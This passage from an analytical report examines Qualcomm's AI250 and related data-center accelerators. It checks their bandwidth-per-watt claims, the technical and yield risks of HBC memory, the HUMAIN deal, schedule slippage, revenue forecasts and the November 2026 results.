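### The efficiency claims and their footnotes

Qualcomm also makes several claims about performance per watt. The footnotes are more modest than the headlines:

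| Headline claim | What Qualcomm compared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6x bandwidth per watt against HBM | Bandwidth per watt, per card | Estimate from competitors' published specifications |
| 4x–8x performance per watt against GPUs | Bandwidth per watt, per card | Estimate |
| Up to 8x tokens per second per watt against GPUs | Decode performance | Estimate for "select models" |
| 200x capacity per watt against SRAM | Memory capacity per watt, per rack | Estimate from competitors' published specifications |

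The second row is the most likely to mislead. On its investor-day slides, Qualcomm (2026) calls the same 4x–8x figure "better decode performance per watt", although the footnote again refers to memory bandwidth. Pialis told investors that the advantage translates directly into a lower total cost of ownership, but it would do so only to the extent that bandwidth limits the customer's workload.

The third row does concern tokens, but Qualcomm doesn't name the models or batch sizes. In the fourth row, Qualcomm compares the amount of memory supported per watt, which has no bearing on response time. Pialis nevertheless presented the 200x figure as HBC's advantage in "ultra-low latency" work, where Attar concedes that SRAM has some advantage.

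The 6x figure can be roughly reproduced. At no more than 2.5 kW per card, the AI250 would have at least 53 GB/s of effective bandwidth per watt. One-sixth of that is 8.9 GB/s per watt, which a Rubin GPU would match if it drew about 2.2 kW. The claim is therefore credible as a ratio of specifications, but it compares bandwidth inside HBC stacks with bandwidth delivered to a GPU.

The bandwidth claim can also be checked against energy use. To read 133 TB/s on 2.5 kW, the AI250 can use at most 2.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for everything on the card, including arithmetic. For the memory alone, Ma and Patterson's generic figures work out to 3.1 picojoules per bit for an HBM4 stack and 7.4 for an LPDDR5 module. HBC saves the energy of driving data out of the stack, so the target is demanding but not absurd.

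The premise that moving data wastes power has outside support. Steven Woo of Rambus, which sells memory-interface chips, said that GPUs spend more than half their power moving data to memory, according to Jon Peddie Research. But if the share were 60%, eliminating it would raise output per watt only 2.5-fold. To reach 8x, Qualcomm would need other savings, perhaps from leaving out arithmetic units that sit idle during decode.

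### Open technical questions

Tom's Hardware said the biggest caveat was that Qualcomm had not explained what the accelerator under the memory does. It might be an engine built only for language models, a general array of arithmetic units or some kind of preprocessing logic. Attar later said that the compute die could be anything from a fixed-function accelerator to a full processor, and that the main processor keeps the complex work. He was describing what HBC could be in general and did not say what the AI250 contains.

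The missing detail matters because bandwidth is useful only if the compute dies can process data that fast. With one user and 8-bit weights, using the full 133 TB/s requires 266 trillion operations per second. If 32 users share each weight, it requires 8.5 quadrillion, roughly half the 8-bit peak that Nvidia lists for a Rubin GPU. Attention in the 70-billion-parameter example requires about 1.1 quadrillion, regardless of the number of users. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and does far more arithmetic per byte, around 240 operations, so its attention would require 32 quadrillion. On models of that kind, the compute dies would probably reach their arithmetic limit long before they used the full bandwidth.

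Tom's Hardware also pointed out that all the DRAM makers have tried near-memory designs and failed to make them popular. Qualcomm replies that language models are now a workload that needs these designs, and that techniques for bonding DRAM to logic are reaching volume manufacturing.

On 21 August 2026, Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) called the reasoning behind HBC sound but the commercial claim unproven, since nobody had benchmarked it independently. On 2 November, Qualcomm announced that its first HBC silicon worked in its San Diego labs. Leong (2026) reported this in *Qualcomm Validates HBC Silicon With Huge 18x Leap In AI Memory Bandwidth*, a headline that could suggest Qualcomm had measured the 18-fold gain. According to Nexithon Technologies, the test covered reading, writing and near-memory calculations at production-like dimensions, but the 18x figure was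 still an estimate for target conditions, as was a new claim of more than five times the bandwidth per watt of projected HBM4. The test is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but it does not establish the bandwidth.

The full report by Shah (2026), also from Counterpoint, lists yield, heat, programmability and immature software among the key risks. Yield is a concern because the manufacturing process bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, which makes it hard to leave out defective dies. If four memory wafers and one logic wafer each had 95% good dies, with defects scattered at random, 77% of the stacks would work. At 90%, 59% would. Spare memory rows can make some of the defective stacks usable.

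Heat is a problem because the memory sits directly on a die that does arithmetic, and DRAM loses its contents faster when hot. Counterpoint credits wafer bonding with keeping temperatures lower, but Qualcomm has released no thermal measurements. Peddie describes an analyst meeting where participants asked about heat, yield and via alignment. Qualcomm kept many specifics confidential, citing its work with memory partners and unannounced products.

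The software has to place each weight and each piece of cache in a stack whose compute die will use it, and keep the load balanced as conversations grow and users come and go. Carvajal (2026), in *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference*, sees promise for decode-heavy and long-context work but calls Qualcomm's software relatively immature. Carvajal expects customers to treat HBC as a niche product unless it has a clear and lasting cost advantage.

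### What a buyer should ask for

Qualcomm advises buyers to look at throughput on realistic workloads and batch sizes, to divide it by watts and dollars, and to count every device a model needs. That is sensible advice, and buyers should apply it to the AI250. They should ask for:

- tokens per second, per user and in total, on a named model at a stated precision, with 1, 32 and 256 users and with both short and very long contexts
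- power measured for the whole rack during those runs, which should last for hours so that any slowdown from heat shows up
- the capacity that sits in HBC stacks, the speed of their link to the main processor, and the compute dies' operations per second in each number format
- prefill time for a 100,000-token prompt, and the cost of any other servers that handle prefill
- the time it takes to get a model of the buyer's own choosing to run well

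The most informative test would run the same job on an AI200 and an AI250 card. If the AI250 is *S* times as fast, the share of decode time that HBC sped up is (1 − 1/*S*) × 18/17, assuming the 18-fold figure is right. A fourfold gain would mean a share of 79%. On the 32-user job, a result near 183 tokens per second per user would show that a real model can use almost all of the 133 TB/s.

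## Delivery, sales, the share price and the analysts' doubts

Qualcomm's shares rose by as much as 20% on 27 October 2025, the day of the announcement, and closed 11% higher. AFP's *Qualcomm shares soar 20% on new AI chip launch* (2025) and Reuters' *Qualcomm announces new AI chips in data center push, shares surge* (Varghese, 2025) both give the 20% peak. Other reports of the peak range from just over 15% to 22%.

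Qualcomm's shares closed at $187.65, according to StockStory's *Qualcomm (QCOM) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2025), up $18.71 from the day before. With about 1.07 billion shares outstanding, the gain added roughly $20 billion to the company's market value. Qualcomm was trading at about 18 times its annual earnings, so the gain implied that investors expected about $1.1 billion a year in extra profit. At the 30% operating margin Qualcomm targets for its chips, the new business would need sales of around $4 billion a year to earn that much.

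Investors had reason to want Qualcomm to build another large business. Phone chips brought in $27.8 billion of its $44.1 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025 (Baburajan, 2026, *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion*). The smartphone market was stagnant, and Apple, a major customer, was replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own.

Some brokers had doubts. *Qualcomm Breakout Confirms Re-Rating as Chipmaker Enters Enterprise AI Race* lists price targets of $225 from Kevin Cassidy of Rosenblatt, $200 from Susquehanna and JP Morgan, and $165 to $170 from UBS and Citigroup. The UBS and Citigroup targets were below that day's closing price.

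The gain did not last. Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), valued the shares held by outside investors at $134 billion on 27 March 2026, which works out to about $125 per share, a quarter less than before the announcement. The memory shortage was already hurting phone makers by then, so the fall doesn't show that investors had lost faith in the accelerators.

### The doubts and Qualcomm's replies

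One common doubt was that Qualcomm had come too late. *Qualcomm's Dragonfly push highlights shift from mobile chips toward cloud AI* (Liu, 2026) listed timing, product performance and execution among the open questions. At the June 2026 investor day, chief executive Cristiano Amon raised the question of timing himself and answered that "it is never too late for Qualcomm", because the market moves fast enough to leave room for better technology. He added that the company had twice moved up the date of its first data-center revenue, from fiscal 2028 to 2027 and then to 2026.

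That reply is weaker than it sounds because the 2026 revenue came from connectivity chips, which carry data between machines and which Qualcomm got by buying Alphawave. The expected date for accelerator revenue has barely changed. In November 2025 Amon already expected HUMAIN, the Saudi company that was the first accelerator customer, to pull sales forward into fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*. In June 2026 chief financial officer Akash Palkhiwala said accelerator revenue would ramp up in the second half of fiscal 2027, from late March to late September 2027.

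Software was another concern. Many AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes time. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen told Qualcomm's executives that software had held back other newcomers, and Louis Miscioscia of Daiwa compared Nvidia's lead to that of Windows. Amon replied that Nvidia's advantage is smaller in inference than in training, and pointed to the progress of Google's accelerators. He also said that Qualcomm had used the older Cloud AI 100 to improve its software and could now get new models running within 24 hours. This is consistent with the conversions that Sada and colleagues described, which took hours, but a model that runs after a day may still need much more work to run fast.

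Qualcomm also bought Modular, whose software lets developers run the same model on different makers' chips. Qualcomm (2026) announced on 29 July that it had completed the purchase. Modular's co-founder Tim Davis told investors that its software ran inference up to 50% faster, but on other companies' hardware. Portable software would make it easier for Nvidia's customers to try a Qualcomm accelerator, and also to switch away from it later.

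In October 2025, HUMAIN was the only named customer. At the investor day, Pialis introduced a video by saying that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would explain how Microsoft "will be deploying HBC within Azure data centers". In it, Nadella praised HBC and looked forward to "building on that together", but did not mention a purchase, quantity or date. Chris Caso of Wolfe Research then asked whether HUMAIN and Microsoft were the two large customers in Qualcomm's forecast. Palkhiwala answered that the two customers in the forecast were global cloud companies buying custom chips.

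By November 2026 Qualcomm counted three customers for "custom silicon and AI accelerators", including Amazon, according to Baburajan. That category combines two product lines, so it is unclear how many of the three are buying accelerators. HUMAIN still appears to be the only customer with a published target for AI200 and AI250 racks.

Qualcomm has abandoned the data-center market once before. It began selling Centriq, a server processor, in November 2017 and retreated in 2018, when it was cutting costs after a hostile takeover bid from Broadcom. Microsoft had publicly worked with Qualcomm on Centriq, so an endorsement from a cloud company is weak evidence of future sales. This time Qualcomm has agreements with Amazon and Meta that cover several generations of chips, which makes a full retreat less likely. But neither agreement is for the AI200 or AI250, and Qualcomm could stay in data centers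 while dropping its accelerator cards.

### HUMAIN's 200 megawatts

In October 2025, Qualcomm and HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, jointly announced that HUMAIN was targeting 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. This was not a firm order, and the companies gave no end date.

At 160 kW per rack, 200 MW could power at most 1,250 racks, or 70,000 cards. At the 140 kW that Qualcomm now lists, the maximum would be about 1,430 racks, or 80,000 cards. Both estimates would be lower if the 200 MW also had to power the building's cooling.

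The companies have not published a price, but a remark by Pialis allows a rough guess. He said "a few gigawatts" of complete systems could bring in the $15 billion that Qualcomm wants from data centers in fiscal 2029. If "a few" means two to four, 200 MW would be worth $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion. The memory alone for 70,000 cards would cost $1.1 billion at the late-2026 contract price of $21 per gigabyte. To make money on the project, Qualcomm would probably have to buy memory for less or charge more than Pialis's remark suggests.

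There is some evidence of actual use. On 31 August 2026 HUMAIN announced that Adobe would move its regional data-captioning work onto HUMAIN's machines, according to Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026). Captioning presumably means writing text descriptions of images or video, which is bulk work of the kind that suits the AI200.

The announcement refers to "Qualcomm Dragonfly AI accelerators" but gives no model number or quantity. They can't be AI250s, because customers weren't due to receive even samples of those until mid-2027. They are most likely AI200s, although the wording doesn't rule out older cards.

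The companies' original plans were broader. When the partnership began in November 2025, Adobe (2025) quoted Amon as saying that HUMAIN could use the AI200 and AI250 for language models and for generating images and video. Cyprus Mail's *Adobe and Qualcomm partner with Saudi backed AI firm Humain* (2025) also reported that Qualcomm's chips would generate videos. Captioning for one customer is a much smaller start and gives little indication of progress toward 200 MW. Neither company had published the number of installed racks by early December 2026.

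### Has Qualcomm kept to its schedule?

A chip maker usually supplies samples for testing before it sells in volume, and months can pass between the two. Qualcomm's dates refer to different stages:

| | Original promise | Status or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| AI200 | Commercially available in 2026 | Selected customers can evaluate it since 17 November 2026 |
| AI250 | Commercially available in 2027 | Sampling in mid-2027 |
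| AI300 | Sampling in 2028 | Unchanged |

The AI200 arrived on time only in a narrow sense. Qualcomm says selected customers can test it on Cirrascale's cloud with their own models and then move "directly into production", but the November announcement mentions no volume shipments. Palkhiwala's forecast also implies that significant accelerator revenue will not come until 2027. When Pialis described the company's entry into data centers in four steps (connectivity, custom chips, the AI250 and server processors), he left out the AI200, which was due that same year.

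In April Qualcomm (2026) announced that "initial shipments" of custom chips to a leading cloud company were on track for later in the year. These are separate from the 2026 shipments of the AI200, though the two are easy to confuse.

Cirrascale charges flat rates, so a customer who measures tokens per second on its service can calculate the cost per token without knowing the price of a card. If customers are free to publish their results, these could also make up for the lack of public benchmarks.

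Qualcomm's wording about the AI250's release has become weaker. In October 2025 it promised commercial availability in 2027. In June 2026 it promised only "commercial sampling" in mid-2027, though it used "commercial availability" for a server processor in the same release. The AI250 could still go on sale in 2027 if customers' tests and the production ramp take less than about six months. But because the manufacturing process is new, 2028 seems at least as likely for large volumes.

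The AI300 would use a second generation of HBC. Qualcomm's design target is an effective bandwidth of about 400 TB/s per card, 54 times the AI200's and three times the AI250's. The AI300 would also replace PCIe with UALink and ESUN, two newer standards for linking accelerators. That change could matter as much as the extra bandwidth, because in the earlier example of eight AI250 cards sharing a model, exchanges between the cards took six times as long as reading the weights.

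Qualcomm promises a new accelerator every year, and its planned dates fit that promise if sampling counts as a release. There is little record to judge the promise by, because customers can use only one of the three accelerators, the AI200. Qualcomm has not yet made two successive accelerators available in volume a year apart.

Qualcomm's fast release schedule also makes the AI200 harder to sell. The company let customers start evaluating it only seven or eight months before it plans to sample a successor with 18 times the effective bandwidth. Customers who don't need the capacity immediately have a good reason to wait.

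### Accelerators and the wider data-center business

Most of the large numbers in Qualcomm's announcements cover four product lines, of which accelerators are one:

| Product line | Named customers | When revenue starts or ramps up |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Amazon | Fiscal 2026 |
| Custom chips | Amazon | October to December 2026 |
| AI accelerators | HUMAIN | Second half of fiscal 2027 |
| Server processors (C1000) | Meta | Second half of fiscal 2028 |

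Meta's agreement, announced in June 2026, is for several generations of server processors, which run general software and coordinate accelerators but do not replace them.

The Amazon agreement followed on 8 September. It covers custom AI inference chips and optical connectivity, and could be worth up to $60 billion through 2036, which averages about $6 billion a year at most and possibly much less. Amazon is buying chips made to its own requirements, so the deal isn't evidence of demand for the AI200. It could still help HBC, which Pialis listed among the technologies Qualcomm can build into custom chips, so HBC could succeed even if few customers buy AI250 cards.

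Qualcomm is targeting revenue of $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and $15 billion in fiscal 2029 from all four lines combined. Palkhiwala said custom chips would be by far the largest part of the $5 billion, with two cloud companies each contributing more than $1 billion. Accelerators would contribute toward the end of the year. When James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether Qualcomm already had orders for the full amount, Palkhiwala said only that he had "high confidence" in the forecast.

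Qualcomm's own guidance gives an idea of how much could come from accelerators. It expects at least $650 million of data-center revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, growth in every quarter after that, and an annual rate of $7 billion by the end of the year, or $1.75 billion per quarter. Growth in equal steps would give:

0.65 + 1.02 + 1.38 + 1.75 = $4.8 billion,

which is close to the target. Suppose the other lines stopped growing after the second quarter, just as accelerator sales began. Accelerators would then supply all the later growth, about $1.1 billion. Qualcomm expects custom chips to keep growing, so the real figure is probably lower. On these assumptions, accelerators would make up less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

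The $15 billion target is harder to assess because Qualcomm hasn't broken it down by product line. The Register considered the target modest compared with established rivals' sales, according to ServerNews' *Qualcomm намерена заработать в 2029 году на чипах для ЦОД $15 млрд* (2026).

### The November 2026 results

Qualcomm published its results for the July–September quarter on 4 November 2026. Revenue fell 7% to $10.44 billion, and phone-chip revenue fell 26% to $5.14 billion. The shares lost more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026).

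The $650 million in data-center revenue that Wheatley also reported for that quarter is the forecast for the next one. Phone, car and internet-of-things chips accounted for all of the chip division's $9.02 billion in revenue, so that total could not have included another $650 million from data centers. Qualcomm does not yet report data-center sales separately, so outsiders can't see whether the AI200 has brought in any money.

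Falling phone sales make the data-center business more important to Qualcomm. Phones supplied 56% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 63% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) notes that the annual report lists Apple's switch to its own modems as a significant risk. In July Qualcomm (2026) forecast that revenue outside phones would grow more than 60% in fiscal 2027, and it repeated the forecast in November. That growth would add at least $7.9 billion to a base of $13.1 billion, and most of the increase would have to come from data centers.

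*Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater* (Prior, 2026) reports that the chip division's pretax margin fell to 24% from 29% a year earlier, prompting a warning from Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon. The lower margin and lower revenue cut the division's quarterly pretax profit from about $2.8 billion to $2.2 billion. Qualcomm has raised its prices and expects the full benefit in the second half of fiscal 2027.

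The data-center business may not restore the margin quickly. Palkhiwala expects custom chips to have a slightly lower gross margin than Qualcomm as a whole, but to raise the operating margin because they need less spending. Accelerators and server processors will cost money in fiscal 2027 before they bring in much revenue. Qualcomm retreated from Centriq under similar pressure to cut costs, so weak phone profits are a risk for the accelerators too.

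On the November earnings call, Amon said, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue." In June he had said that Qualcomm had secured the wafers and memory for its $5 billion forecast and the memory for its HBC commitments. Both statements can be true if Qualcomm has enough supply to meet its forecast but not to exceed it. They also partly answer the question of whether it can get memory during the shortage, although Amon gave no prices.

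Outsiders can't check Amon's claim about demand for the accelerators without order or shipment numbers. Qualcomm's results for the April–June 2027 quarter, probably due in late July, should be the first to include the accelerator ramp that Palkhiwala forecast.
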